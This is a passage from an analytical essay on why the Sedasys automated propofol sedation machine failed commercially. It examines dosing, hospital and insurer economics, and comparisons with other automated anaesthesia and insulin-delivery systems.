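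The doses at Virginia Mason are more revealing. The average colonoscopy patient there received 250.7 milligrams of propofol, 2.4 times as much as in the trial. One reason is that endoscopists gradually stopped giving fentanyl and used more propofol to compensate. Even so, the dose is surprisingly high. For an 80 kg patient, allowing three minutes for the loading dose and 22.2 for the procedure, the average rate is:

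250.7 mg ÷ (80 kg × 25.2 min) = 0.124 mg/kg/min = 124 µg/kg/min

That rate is well above the label's range for sedation, which ends at 75, and within its range for surgery under general anaesthesia. The loading dose and any extra doses inflate the figure, and patients' weights varied, but the average patient would have had to weigh about 133 kg for the rate to be as low as 75.

Lin and colleagues call this moderate sedation. They recorded alertness when patients arrived in the recovery room, not during the procedure, so some patients may have been more deeply sedated than the approval allowed. If so, endoscopists did want more than light sedation, as the critics said, but the machine could provide it. After its cautious start, Sedasys allowed rates of up to 200 µg/kg/min, so a team willing to wait had little need to work around the limits.

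The version used in Seattle may also have limited extra doses more strictly. According to Lin and colleagues, it blocked both the extra-dose button and rate increases when a patient had trouble breathing or failed to respond, whereas the FDA found that only the 90-second wait blocked the button in the trial. Ethicon changed the software between approval and launch, which could account for the difference. Any tighter limits evidently did not stop the unit's staff from giving as much propofol as they wanted.

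### Hospitals that never tried it

Sedasys sold poorly because of the hospitals that never used it, and most of them could not have learned its faults from experience. The University of Chicago, for example, had sent gastroenterologists and nurses to training sessions but had not begun using the machine when Ethicon withdrew it. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who directed anaesthesia services there, told Ready that he had been prepared to try it and that uptake elsewhere was "extraordinarily slow".

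A buyer could still have rejected Sedasys without trying it, because its approved indication limited it to moderate sedation. That limit would have mattered most to units where anaesthesia professionals already gave propofol. Those units accounted for more than half of American outpatient colonoscopies by 2015. Virginia Mason's results could not reassure them, because it had switched to Sedasys from midazolam and fentanyl. For a unit used to deep sedation, Sedasys meant lighter sedation, a slower start and more work for its own nurses.

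The slow start and the inability to raise the dose are less convincing reasons not to buy. A unit would discover them mainly by using the machine, and the best-documented user coped with both. But they probably counted against Sedasys in units that did mostly upper endoscopies.

Units that still relied on midazolam and fentanyl were in the same position as Virginia Mason, and the machine's design gave them little reason to refuse it. Some were clinics that could not use it because of the on-site rule. But others were hospitals with anaesthetists in the building, and a poor fit with endoscopy does not explain why they did not adopt a machine that shortened recovery and pleased the doctors who used it.

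## The view that buyers had little to gain

A hospital that moved its endoscopy patients from midazolam to Sedasys had to pay Johnson and Johnson for every case, and insurers did not pay the hospital any more for using it. This could explain why even hospitals with anaesthetists on site ignored the machine. On this view, Sedasys could save a lot of money, but the savings would have gone to insurers and patients while the endoscopy unit paid the fee.

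### The prices behind the headlines

Press reports described Sedasys as far cheaper than an anaesthesiologist. Becker's ASC cites Wall Street Journal figures of about $150 a procedure for Sedasys and $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015) repeats the Washington Post's figures of $150 to $200 for Sedasys and about $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist.

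Virginia Mason, the first American user of Sedasys, paid much less than that, about $50 a case, according to *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015). Ethicon kept ownership of the machines, so the hospital had no upfront cost. The $50 may have been an introductory price or may have left out supplies. Users had to buy electrode pads and pre-filled propofol cassettes from Ethicon, and Jeffrey Apfelbaum of the University of Chicago told Ready it was unclear whether savings on anaesthesia would cover their cost.

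Anaesthesia also cost less than the headline figures. The range of $600 to $2,000 probably reflects what anaesthesiologists billed, and insurers rarely pay bills in full. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Truven Health Analytics Study Shows Use of Anesthesia for Colonoscopies Increasing*, the average price of a colonoscopy for commercially insured patients was $475 higher with anaesthesia in a doctor's office ($1,515 instead of $1,040) and $392 higher in a hospital ($2,200 instead of $1,808).

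National spending points to a similar figure. Liu, Waxman and colleagues (2012), in *Eliminating Discretionary Use of Anesthesia Providers During Gastroenterology Procedures*, estimated that Americans had 12.5 million of these procedures in 2009 and that anaesthesia for them cost $1.3 billion. About 30% of the procedures involved anaesthesia services, so the average payment was:

$1.3 billion ÷ (0.30 × 12.5 million) ≈ $350

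Ethicon paid for this research, but the estimate makes anaesthesia look cheaper than the press figures do, which was not in the company's interest.

### Who paid for sedation

American insurers covered sedation by the endoscopist's own team as part of the endoscopy fee, but made an additional payment if an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist sedated the patient. Sedasys was a tool for the endoscopist's team, so a unit that used it had nothing extra to bill. Virginia Mason absorbed the cost and did not charge its patients.

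Some endoscopy practices made money from the additional payment. In ReachMD's *Payment and Implications of Sedation in Endoscopy*, Douglas Rex, who led the worldwide study of endoscopists giving propofol, explains that these practices hire nurse anaesthetists, bill insurers for their services, pay their salaries and keep the rest. They also spend less on other nurses, because the nurse anaesthetist sedates and watches the patient. *Staffing at Ambulatory Endoscopy Centers in the United States* (Agrawal and Jain, 2018) surveyed 65 endoscopy units in Texas and found that 30 used an anaesthesia professional for every case. Of the 63 that used one at all, 49 had no additional nurse in the room when they did.

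Propofol without a machine had the same problem as Sedasys. Endoscopists who directed nurses to give it by hand had a good safety record and no fee to pay, yet the method spread slowly. An editorial quoted by Ready blamed legal and regulatory obstacles, local politics and "a virtual absence of financial incentives". Sedasys offered a way round some of the legal obstacles, but it did nothing about the lack of payment and added a charge. (Rex, who gives propofol this way and doesn't bill for it, also blames fear of lawsuits, so money was not the only brake.)

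### The growth of anaesthesia in endoscopy

Separate payment was not the only reason anaesthesia services spread, but it meant that only the payers bore the extra cost. *Substantial Increase in Anesthesia Assistance for Outpatient Colonoscopy and Associated Cost Nationwide* (2019) covers 4.6 million procedures at more than 600 American hospitals. It reports that the share of outpatient colonoscopies with anaesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015. The median cost of a colonoscopy was higher with anaesthesia, by $182 for commercially insured patients and $233 for uninsured ones. Applying the lower figure to all 1.67 million patients who had anaesthesia gives roughly $300 million at those hospitals alone.

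National spending on anaesthesia for endoscopy more than tripled between 2003 and 2009. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to more frequent use, since the payment per case hardly changed. They classed $1.1 billion of the $1.3 billion spent as potentially unnecessary because the patients were at low risk. Use also varied by region more than medical need can easily explain. Among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, anaesthesia professionals attended nearly 48% of procedures in the Northeast and 14% in the West. According to RAND, annual spending on low-risk patients continued to grow, from $7.69 million per million commercially insured people in 2010 to $10.66 million in 2013.

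Around 2007, AORN's *Anesthesia and the New Economics of GI* described insurers as unwilling to pay for anaesthesia in routine colonoscopies, and one gastroenterologist thought the days of generous payment were "in full wane". That prediction proved wrong over the next eight years. *Anesthesia and Colonoscopy* (2025), from the billing company Coronis Health, says that payers responded to the growing volume with new procedure codes and policy changes. Medicare, however, began to count anaesthesia as part of a routine screening colonoscopy, which removed the patient's share of the bill (Healio's *Anesthesia services in GI procedures increasing, often in low-risk patients*, 2016). These patients therefore had no financial reason to accept a machine in place of an anaesthetist.

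Patients outside that rule could still pay a lot. *Endoscopist-Directed Sedation Rarely Fails* (2021) cites a study of commercially insured people whose endoscopist was in their insurer's network. Nearly one in eight received a surprise out-of-network bill. Most of these bills came from using an out-of-network anaesthesiologist, with a median of $488. But patients usually learn of such a bill after the procedure, when it is too late to ask for a cheaper method.

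The same paper shows how little anaesthesia a health system may use when its doctors don't earn from it. At American veterans' hospitals, only 4.1% of routine endoscopies between 2009 and 2013 involved anaesthesia services. Sedation with the older drugs failed in 313 of 302,247 procedures, or 0.10%, at hospitals that could have provided anaesthesia. That count includes only patients who came back for a repeat procedure within three months, so it misses those who got through the procedure in great discomfort, but even ten times as many failures would be only 1%.

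Payment only partly explains the rise in anaesthesia use. A 2016 MDedge conference report noted that use was also rising in veterans' hospitals. Many patients and endoscopists prefer deep sedation.

### A unit with 20 colonoscopies a day

A worked example shows who would have gained from the machine. The Texas units averaged 3.4 procedure rooms and 796 procedures a month, or about 11 procedures per room per working day, so a unit doing 20 colonoscopies a day would need about two rooms. The other inputs are assumptions, some based on the prices above.

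| Assumption | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sedasys fee, including supplies | $150 a patient | Press reports |
| Payment for anaesthesia | $400 a patient | Rounded from the Truven prices |
| Patient's share of that payment | 20% | Assumed |
| Nurse who gives sedation | $400 a day per room | Assumed |
| Nurse anaesthetist | $1,000 a day | Assumed |

A unit that starts with nurse sedation keeps its nurses and pays 20 × $150 = $3,000 a day for the machine. A unit that starts with anaesthesia-led propofol also has to put a sedation nurse back in each room, which costs $800. If it employs its own nurse anaesthetists, it loses their profit as well:

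Lost profit = (20 × $400) − (2 × $1,000) = $6,000

Total loss = $6,000 + $3,000 + $800 = $9,800

If the unit has to pay for an anaesthesia professional to meet the on-site rule, that adds $1,000. The daily results are:

| Switch to Sedasys from | Unit, no on-site professional to pay | Unit, one to pay | Insurers | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse sedation | −$3,000 | −$4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Propofol from an outside anaesthesia group | −$3,800 | −$4,800 | +$6,400 | +$1,600 |
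| Propofol from the unit's own nurse anaesthetists | −$9,800 | −$10,800 | +$6,400 | +$1,600 |

The unit loses money in every case, before counting any gain from faster recovery. Insurers and patients together save $8,000 a day if the machine replaces anaesthesia, and nothing if it replaces midazolam given by a nurse. When the patient pays no share of the cost of a screening colonoscopy, the insurer keeps the entire saving.

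At Virginia Mason's price of $50 a case, each of the unit's daily losses would be $2,000 smaller. The first switch would then cost $1,000 a day, which is fairly little for a unit whose 20 colonoscopies bring in about $36,000 at the hospital price. But a practice with its own nurse anaesthetists would lose $6,800 a day even if Ethicon gave the machine away.

The example also suggests that much of the promised saving did not come from labour. A nurse anaesthetist who costs $1,000 a day and sees ten patients costs $100 per patient, or $60 after subtracting the cost of the sedation nurse, who is no longer needed. Sedasys was more expensive than that at $150 per patient and slightly cheaper at $50. It looked like a bargain compared with what insurers paid for anaesthesia, but not compared with the wages of the person it replaced. This conclusion depends on the assumed wage and a full schedule.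 The machine would compare better if an anaesthesiologist staffed each room or the schedule were half empty.

Insurers could have given units a reason to buy Sedasys by sharing their savings. A payment of $200 to the unit for each Sedasys patient would have covered the machine and the nurse, and still halved the cost of anaesthesia. But it would not have satisfied a practice earning $300 a patient from its own nurse anaesthetists.

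Virginia Mason had a different reason to buy Sedasys. It did not have enough anaesthesiologists to meet demand in endoscopy, and its anaesthesia department could not add staff at short notice. Otto Lin, who led the studies of Sedasys there, told Ready that the anaesthesiologists supported the machine and that the hospital probably could not have adopted it against their wishes. The anaesthesiologists had little to lose, since they were already turning work away. The hospital could give propofol to patients who would otherwise have had midazolam, and thought that was worth $50.

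### Whether faster recovery could pay for the machine

The main objection to these sums is that a unit whose patients wake sooner can treat more of them. Andrea Cannon, clinical director of an endoscopy centre near Philadelphia, told AORN that anaesthesia providers let the centre do four or five more procedures a day, so the anaesthesia group "pays for itself". Sedasys used the same drug, propofol, so a unit that relied on midazolam might see this gain, but one where anaesthesia providers already gave propofol could not expect it.

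Shorter recovery is worth little unless it leads to more procedures. Saving 15 minutes for each of 20 patients a day frees five hours of recovery-room time. If one nurse watches two patients at once, that saves two and a half hours of nursing time, worth about $125 at the assumed wage of about $50 an hour.

Extra patients are worth much more. Suppose each additional colonoscopy brings in $500 after its other costs. If x is the number of extra patients, the unit breaks even on a $150 fee when:

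500x = 150 × (20 + x)

The unit would need about 8.6 more patients a day, rounded up to nine, an increase of almost half. At $50 a case, it would need only three more.

Three more patients is plausible if the recovery room limits how many the unit can treat. If the limit is the number of doctors or procedure rooms, an empty recovery bed doesn't help. Rex sees no evidence that anaesthesiologists in general increase the number of cases, though an efficient one can. Adam Jacob of the Mayo Clinic writes in AORN's *Make the Right Choice for Safe Sedation* that paying for propofol is cost-neutral only if staff use the faster recovery to treat more patients. Studies often found no such increase, because staff still had to finish paperwork and teach patients what to do at home.

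Propofol can get credit for time saved by other changes. In July 2021 the University of Colorado Hospital replaced nurse sedation with propofol given by anaesthesia staff. Mariotti, Pattee and colleagues (2023), in *Operational outcomes of propofol sedation versus fentanyl, midazolam and diphenhydramine sedation*, found that the average time a colonoscopy patient spent in the procedure room fell from 54 minutes to 34. But the time from the start of sedation to the insertion of the endoscope fell by only 2.1 minutes. The hospital had also moved patient consent from the procedure room to the waiting area, which probably accounts for most of the other 18 minutes and could have been done without changing the drug. The stay in recovery fell by two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

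Virginia Mason did better than this, with recovery about 15 minutes shorter, more procedures and less overtime. So the machine could perhaps have paid for itself at $50 in a well-organised unit that had been using midazolam, but that would have been hard at $150.

### The manufacturer's return

Charging per case made Sedasys easy for hospitals to try, but Ethicon earned money slowly because it had to build and maintain each machine before collecting anything, and its income depended on how often hospitals used the machines.

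The potential market was large. If all 15 million people whom the company considered candidates had used Sedasys once a year at $150, it would have brought in $2.25 billion annually. The actual income must have been tiny. Virginia Mason did 9,468 colonoscopies and 4,876 upper endoscopies in 2013. Even if Ethicon had signed up five hospitals of that size, and all of them had used Sedasys for every patient, the annual income would have been:

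5 × 14,344 × $150 ≈ $10.8 million

At $50 a case, Ethicon's revenue would have been $3.6 million. The true figure was certainly lower, since the hospitals used the machine only for low-risk patients. Ethicon had to use this revenue to pay for a factory, technical support and two follow-up studies planned to include almost 8,300 patients in total.

Johnson & Johnson expected sales of at least $70 billion in 2015, so Sedasys was financially negligible to the company. On 19 January 2016, it announced a restructuring of its medical device business to save $800 million to $1 billion a year (Johnson & Johnson, 2016). It dropped Sedasys two months later. Ethicon told Ready that safety concerns had played no part in the decision. Ethicon had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the rest of the record.

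Despite the low income, hospitals might eventually have bought more. Ethicon had deliberately limited the launch, and some hospitals were waiting. Kirk Shelley, an anaesthesiologist at Yale, which had no plans to use Sedasys at the time, told Ready that an administrator should "let the others innovate around me and then step into the game". A hospital with little to gain lost almost nothing by waiting, while Ethicon had to keep spending each month on a product with a handful of users.

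### Payment and staffing in 2025 and 2026

The financial case for the machine has improved since then, mainly because anaesthesia professionals have become scarce. Becker's ASC's *5 forces shaping anesthesia in 2026* cites a projected American shortage of 6,300 anaesthesiologists by 2036, and 56.9% of current anaesthesiologists are 55 or older. Demand has also grown. Medical societies lowered the starting age for bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45, which made another 19 million people eligible, according to Becker's ASC's *Gastroenterology's anesthesia staffing conundrum*.

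Meanwhile, insurers are paying less. Medicare's payment for anaesthesia fell by 8.2% from 2019 to 2024 and by another 2.83% in 2025, and the insurer UnitedHealthcare cut its payments to independent nurse anaesthetists in some states by 15%, as Becker’s ASC's *The labor cost ASCs can no longer get around* reports. Medicare pays for anaesthesia in units that reflect the procedure and the time it takes. Newitt (2026), in *Medicare’s 2027 anesthesia cut*, gives a rate of about $20.50 a unit for 2026 and a proposed rate of $20.21 for 2027. Assuming five units for a colonoscopy, ten Medicare patients bring in:

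10 × 5 × $20.50 = $1,025 a day

That barely covers the $1,000 assumed above for a nurse anaesthetist, and the real cost may now be higher. Benefits, taxes and other expenses add about $51,000 a year to the salary, according to *The $51K gap between a CRNA's salary and what ASCs actually pay* (Newitt, 2026). A unit with many commercially insured patients can still profit from anaesthesia, but one that treats mostly Medicare patients may have to subsidise it.

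The share of surgery centres that pay anaesthesia groups a stipend, on top of what the groups collect from insurers, rose from 28% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to Becker's ASC's *Is the anesthesia shortage now the real limit on ASC growth?*.

A large enough stipend would reverse the result of the worked example. A unit with an outside anaesthesia group would lose $2,800 a day by switching to a machine at $50 a case if it also had to pay for an on-site professional. That is $700,000 over 250 working days, so the unit would come out ahead if switching ended a stipend larger than that. Without the on-site professional, the threshold falls to $450,000. At $150 a case, the thresholds are $1.2 million with the professional and $950,000 without, which would be large stipends for a centre with two rooms.

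A machine would also have to compete with midazolam, which needs only a nurse and has no per-case fee. When anaesthesia staff are unavailable, endoscopy centres may fall back on ordinary intravenous sedation, according to *Anesthesia coverage becomes ASC make-or-break issue* (Becker's ASC). The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2024) itself now advises hospitals to train doctors and nurses in moderate sedation for endoscopy. Medicare now pays separately for this sedation, though *How Much Does Moderate Sedation by Same Physician* puts the doctor's fee at only $11 for the first 15 minutes.

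New businesses are forming around this kind of sedation. One of them, SedAssure in New York, offers to help surgery centres provide sedation despite the shortage. *New York sedation provider aims to tackle labor shortages* (Becker's ASC) reports that in the company's own survey of 150 centre leaders, 45% had trouble finding anaesthesia staff in the past 30 days, and 69% saw endoscopy as an opportunity to expand moderate sedation. SedAssure's chief executive, Marc Koch, is apparently the anaesthesiologist who urged the FDA in 2005 to keep propofol restricted to people trained in general anaesthesia.

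Gastroenterologists are also returning to the idea of giving propofol themselves. Early survey results presented at their 2025 annual meeting showed that most were interested in doing so, especially after training, according to The Hospitalist. If they succeed, a new Sedasys would have to justify its fee when the same drug could be given with an ordinary pump, as nurses at Virginia Mason did after Ethicon withdrew the machine.

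## How the explanations fare against other automated systems

Sedasys had all five problems, so its history alone can't show which did the most damage. Other products had only some of the problems, and the five explanations predict different outcomes for those products.

If thin safety evidence stalls a product, other systems with equally small trials should stall too. If anaesthesia professionals decide whether a system succeeds, those that leave them in charge should sell and those that replace them should fail. If the approval conditions are to blame, a product should do better in countries that do not impose them. If a machine suits the work badly, it should fail under any regulator. If sales depend on the buyer's gain, products should sell where the buyer also keeps the savings.

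### Sedasys in Canada and Europe

The closest comparison is Sedasys itself, because Canadian and European regulators approved it three years before the FDA did. Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2010) announced both approvals on 3 May 2010. The European approval covered colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, while the Canadian one covered only colonoscopy, where the 2007 trial had found a clear benefit. An Ethicon executive looked forward to a launch in both markets "as early as the end of this year", according to *J&J’s Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System* (Becker's ASC).

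It is unclear whether that launch ever happened, and sales abroad were most likely tiny or nil. The FDA wrote in 2013 that Sedasys had "not been withdrawn from the market", which would be true even if nobody had bought one. ICIJ's *Device Recall SEDASYS*, a record of the 2015 recall, lists no foreign country, although such records normally list the other countries a device has gone to. The detailed reports of routine use are also American, and the earliest patients in them are from September 2014. If European hospitals had been using the machine since 2010, someone would probably have published the results.

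If Ethicon offered Sedasys abroad and foreign hospitals turned it down, the American on-site rule can't be the main cause of the failure. (The announcement says that "healthcare professional teams" could use Sedasys in Canada and does not mention an anaesthetist nearby, though it may not have listed every condition.) If Ethicon never launched it abroad, the lack of sales there reflects only the company's priorities.

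The one firm result is that the safety evidence was enough for some regulators. Two other regulatory systems accepted the machine within three months of the FDA's refusal. However, the European approval is a weaker endorsement than FDA approval would have been, because Europe reviews devices more lightly.

### End-tidal control

Many operations use an inhaled anaesthetic instead of propofol. The patient breathes from a circuit that recycles exhaled gas, and the anaesthesia machine adds fresh gas and drug vapour. Under manual control, the anaesthetist sets the gas flow and the vaporiser, monitors the drug concentration in the patient's exhaled breath, and keeps adjusting the settings as the body absorbs the drug. With end-tidal control, the anaesthetist sets target concentrations of drug and oxygen for the end of each exhalation. Software then measures every breath and adjusts the gas mixer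 and the vaporiser to reach those targets.

GE sells this as an optional feature, Et Control, on its anaesthesia machines. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, a post on the blog Higher Plane of Anesthesia, calls it the first closed-loop anaesthesia system to reach the market. It went on sale in Europe in 2010 and was available in 101 countries by the time the FDA approved it on 17 March 2022, according to Innolitics' *Et Control*, a copy of the agency's summary. GE HealthCare promised an American launch within months. In October 2026, an anaesthesiologist from Houston said on TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026), a podcast series from the specialty's annual meeting, that it was available in the US. None of these sources gives the number of anaesthetists who use it.

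The main American trial took place at four centres in 2017 and 2018. It compared 100 patients on end-tidal control with 108 whose anaesthetists adjusted the gas by hand. The drug concentration stayed close to its steady level for 91.7% of the time with the software and 80.8% by hand. For sevoflurane, a common inhaled anaesthetic, "close" meant within 0.2 percentage points or 5% of the level, whichever was wider. A second analysis used the targets that the anaesthetists had set or written down, and the gap was much wider, at 98.0% compared with 45.9%. The first analysis is fairer, since someone working by hand may be content with a steady reading a little off the target. The trial would count as a success if the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than manual control.

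Adverse events occurred in 34 of 104 patients with the software and 41 of 116 without it, and investigators attributed none of the events to the software. By the rule of three, the absence of device-related events in 104 patients rules out only a rate above about 1 in 35, whereas the Sedasys trial ruled out a rate of serious harm above 1 in 165. Yet the FDA approved end-tidal control for all adults, whatever the procedure and however ill the patient, and did not convene an advisory panel. GE's small trial would have been hard to defend if the FDA had judged both machines by trial results alone, though GE could also cite published experience from abroad.

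The agency had good reason to treat them differently. Every patient in the GE trial had an anaesthetist at their side and either a breathing tube or a laryngeal mask (a tube with a soft cuff that sits over the entrance to the windpipe). Too much drug may lower such a patient's blood pressure, but a ventilator keeps them breathing. Inhaled anaesthetic also leaves the body through the lungs, and raising the flow of fresh gas washes it out of the lungs and the breathing circuit. The GE machine has a "purge" function that does this to speed up waking.

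The safety checks also rely on the anaesthetist. Before automatic control can start, the software confirms that the right gas sensor is present, looks for leaks and checks the sensor against a sample of fresh gas. During the operation a separate supervisor program monitors for faults, and if one occurs the machine can increase the gas flow or leave automatic control. Sedasys could respond to trouble by stopping the propofol, because a patient who woke during a colonoscopy came to little harm. Stopping the anaesthetic during abdominal surgery is much worse, so end-tidal control needs someone competent to take over.

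Hospitals gain directly from the software because they keep whatever it saves on drug. In an earlier American study, the average flow of fresh gas was 29% lower with the software (1.78 litres a minute instead of 2.51). GE's estimate of a 22% saving is shaky, because it averages the results for three drugs and depends heavily on a 46% saving with desflurane, for which there were only three patients in each group. It is also doubtful that the software saves time. FDA's public page, *Et Control*, lists reduced workload among the benefits, but anaesthetists in the earlier study changed the settings an average of 26 times per case with or without the software. Most still found it easier to use.

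The success of end-tidal control is consistent with four of the explanations. The system takes no work away from anaesthetists, its approval conditions leave its purpose intact, it fits the way anaesthetists already work, and the buyer keeps the savings. Only the explanation that a small trial stalls a product fits poorly. The case also weakens the common excuse that delay made Sedasys fail. End-tidal control reached the United States 12 years after Europe, four times the Sedasys delay, and still went on sale, so a long delay is not enough to stop a product, at least when the company can sell it elsewhere in the meantime.

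### Target-controlled infusion

Target-controlled infusion shows the difference between regulators most clearly, because anaesthetists in most of the world use these pumps but those in the United States can't buy them.

To hold the blood concentration Cb at the anaesthetist's target, the pump takes the compartment model described earlier and sets the rate of change of Cb to zero, which gives:

R = V·[(k10 + k12 + k13)·Cb − k12·Cm − k13·Cf]

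At the start, muscle and fat contain no drug (Cm and Cf are zero), so the rate R is high. As they take up the drug, R falls towards V·k10·Cb, the rate at which the body eliminates it. For a 50 kg patient and a target of 6 micrograms per millilitre, the first commercial system had to deliver 84 milligrams in the first minute, then about 18 milligrams a minute for four minutes and 16 a minute for the next five. Because the loop is open, the anaesthetist has to raise the target if the patient is too lightly anaesthetised.

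John Glen, who helped to develop propofol at the British company ICI (later part of AstraZeneca), describes that system's development in a textbook edited by Absalom and Mason (2017), *Total Intravenous Anesthesia and Target Controlled Infusions*. Glen was at first unconvinced that the benefits would justify the cost. The company was persuaded after academics had built their own versions and engineers had found a way to make the pump accept only the company's own electronically tagged syringes. Glen thinks the company would probably not have paid for the development without that lock.

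The company sent eight clinical studies to drug regulators in Europe and the United States in 1995. European approvals began in 1996. The FDA refused approval in 2001, saying that imprecise dosing posed an unacceptable risk, and the company withdrew its application in 2004.

The imprecision was real. In general surgery, the propofol level in patients' blood was typically 16% above the pump's prediction, and in heart surgery 25%. But the pump did not create most of this variation. At a steady infusion rate, the concentration settles at:

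Cb = R ÷ (V·k10)

A patient who eliminates propofol 25% faster than the model assumes ends up with a level 20% lower than intended, whether a computer or an anaesthetist chose the rate. The company made this argument to the FDA without success. A later theoretical paper proved that computer-controlled pumps don't create or remove the variation between patients. The FDA's objection looks weak, because it already allowed anaesthetists to set propofol rates by hand. The agency may have worried that users would mistake a displayed estimate of the concentration for a measurement.

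In Europe, drug regulators approved advice on target concentrations for the propofol label, and a notified body, an organisation that checks devices against European law, separately confirmed that the pump worked as designed. Makers of later pumps, which accept any brand of propofol, only had to show that the pump delivered the dose the model calculated. They could justify their targets from published studies and did not have to involve the drug regulator. In the United States, the company had to submit the drug advice and the device together for premarket approval. Sedasys had a similar difficulty when Ethicon's instructions for the machine conflicted with the propofol label.

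Target-controlled infusion pumps sold far better than closed-loop systems. Absalom, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Target-Controlled Infusion*, estimate that companies had sold about 25,000 of the first pumps and, between 2004 and 2013, more than 36,000 of their successors. The pumps were approved or available in at least 96 countries. Some of these writers helped to develop the technique and may have overestimated its sales, but even half that number would be a large market.

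The FDA's refusal explains why the pumps did not reach American hospitals in 2001, but it explains their absence over the next 25 years less well. Speakers on another episode of TopMedTalk, from November 2026, attributed that absence mainly to the need for a company to invest in an FDA application. Patents on the original brand of propofol began to expire around 2002, which removed the reason ICI had paid for the first system. A pump maker that won approval now would bear the whole cost, and competitors could follow with the same published models.

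Opposition from anaesthesia professionals can't explain any of this, since they run the pump in every country. A poor fit with their work can't explain it either. When 30 anaesthetists in Glasgow tried a prototype, 27 said it had changed how they used propofol, mainly because it was easier and they felt more certain of the effect.

### Propofol loops guided by BIS

BIS-guided loops add the missing measurement and leave an anaesthetist in charge. If protecting anaesthetists' jobs were enough to sell a machine, these loops should have sold well.

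It is unclear which of these closed loops a hospital can buy in 2026. *Higher Plane of Anesthesia* claims that none of the earlier ones it describes, including those guided by BIS, was ever on sale or in routine use. That may be too sweeping, because a Chinese company supplied the closed-loop pump for the 2015 trial in three hospitals, and *Closing the Loop on Perioperative Safety*, in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, describes a current product that controls sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. Its author, Daniel Cole, president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, does not name the product or say where it is sold. None of these loops appears to have FDA approval. A few may be available in China or elsewhere, but there is no sign of a market anything like the one for target-controlled infusion.

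American regulation can't fully explain why closed-loop systems stalled, because European hospitals bought many target-controlled pumps but very few closed-loop systems. The two products use the same drug and the same staff, but closing the loop adds little benefit, since the trials found no clear improvement in patients' health and no saving in propofol. The hospital still pays for an anaesthetist and may also need new pumps and monitors. Cole adds that staff must learn how to override the system, and that automation does not shift responsibility. The anaesthetist remains liable for a dose that someone else's software chose.

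Systems guided by BIS have a further handicap, because muscle activity can distort the signal. End-tidal control measures the drug itself, with a gas sensor that anaesthetists already trust. An anaesthetist who has to keep checking whether the reading is believable gains little from letting the system control the pump. This counts as a poor fit with the work, but a different one from the slow start that Sedasys's critics complained about.

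Research on automated anaesthesia continues despite the commercial setbacks. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) describes a registered trial in which software trained by reinforcement learning controls the anaesthetic during surgical abortions, with no anaesthesiologist involved in the dosing decisions. A product based on this software would face the same professional and regulatory questions as Sedasys.

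### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An overdose of insulin can kill, yet companies now sell closed-loop systems that give it at home with no health professional present. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar about every five minutes, and software raises, lowers or stops the flow from a small pump. In most systems, the wearer still tells the software about meals.

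Glucose is a good target because it is a substance in the body with an agreed healthy range, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, and doctors know that high levels over many years damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A trial that shows more time in that range therefore shows a benefit patients care about, which is not true of time in range on a BIS monitor. Glucose trials also collect data quickly. One reading every five minutes gives roughly 26,000 readings per person in a three-month trial, whereas a colonoscopy under Sedasys lasted only about 20 minutes.

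Target-controlled infusion sold widely although it measures nothing, so a product can sell without good measurement. But good measurement made it much easier to argue that automated insulin delivery was safe without a professional present. It also helped that low blood sugar usually develops over tens of minutes or longer and that the wearer can often correct it by eating something sweet, whereas a patient who stops breathing under propofol can't rescue themselves.

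The regulatory route for automated insulin systems became clear early. The FDA published guidance on them in 2012 and in September 2016 approved the first one that adjusted insulin both up and down, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, six months after Ethicon gave up on Sedasys. In 2019 it created a lower-risk category for the dosing software, with set requirements that later companies could follow. Sedasys also had its own category, but no other product ever joined it. The FDA still orders follow-up studies of some insulin systems, but their makers, unlike Ethicon, can sell to their main customers before the results are in.

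No profession lost fees either, because patients and parents had done most of the work that the loop took over, unpaid and often at night. They notice the benefit themselves, and American insurers commonly cover the equipment.

Rokach's figures suggest how far insulin is ahead. Of 8,532 registered trials of medical AI up to April 2026, 184 involved semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems, and 68% of those, about 125, concerned glucose. Anaesthesia, breathing support, blood pressure drugs and nerve stimulation accounted for the remaining 59 or so. These figures measure trials rather than sales, and language models did most of the sorting, but the gap is too wide for classification errors to explain.

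Automated insulin delivery does little to show which of the five explanations is right, because they all predict its success. It had better evidence, no professional rival, workable conditions, a good fit and a clear gain for users. It does refute the broader claim that regulators or the public will not accept a machine that gives a dangerous drug without a professional present.

### Fospropofol and remimazolam

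Two drug makers tried to meet the same need as Sedasys with drugs instead of a machine. If an endoscopy unit's own nurses were allowed to give a drug that sedated patients quickly, the unit would not need an anaesthesia professional or a computer.

Fospropofol, which the Japanese company Eisai sold as Lusedra, is a compound that the body converts into propofol. The FDA approved it in December 2008, but with conditions of use that differed from those originally proposed, according to Scrip's *US clears Eisai's fospropofol for use by anaesthesiologists*. The headline indicates that the approval limited the drug's use to specialists. Consistent with that limit, the agency refused Sedasys fourteen months later partly because it would have let other staff give propofol.

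Eisai later discontinued fospropofol in the United States. Mahmoud and Mason suggest two likely reasons. The drug took longer to work than propofol (4 to 13 minutes) and patients recovered more slowly, and it often caused tingling and itching around the genitals and anus. It also had advantages, including less pain on injection. As with Sedasys, Mahmoud and Mason do not mention the restriction on who could give it.

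The restriction and the slow onset probably hurt fospropofol in combination, because either alone would have left it with some possible customers. Anaesthetists could already give propofol, which was faster and available as a cheap generic, so they had little reason to switch. A nurse-led clinic might have accepted a slower drug to avoid needing an anaesthetist, but the approval ruled that out.

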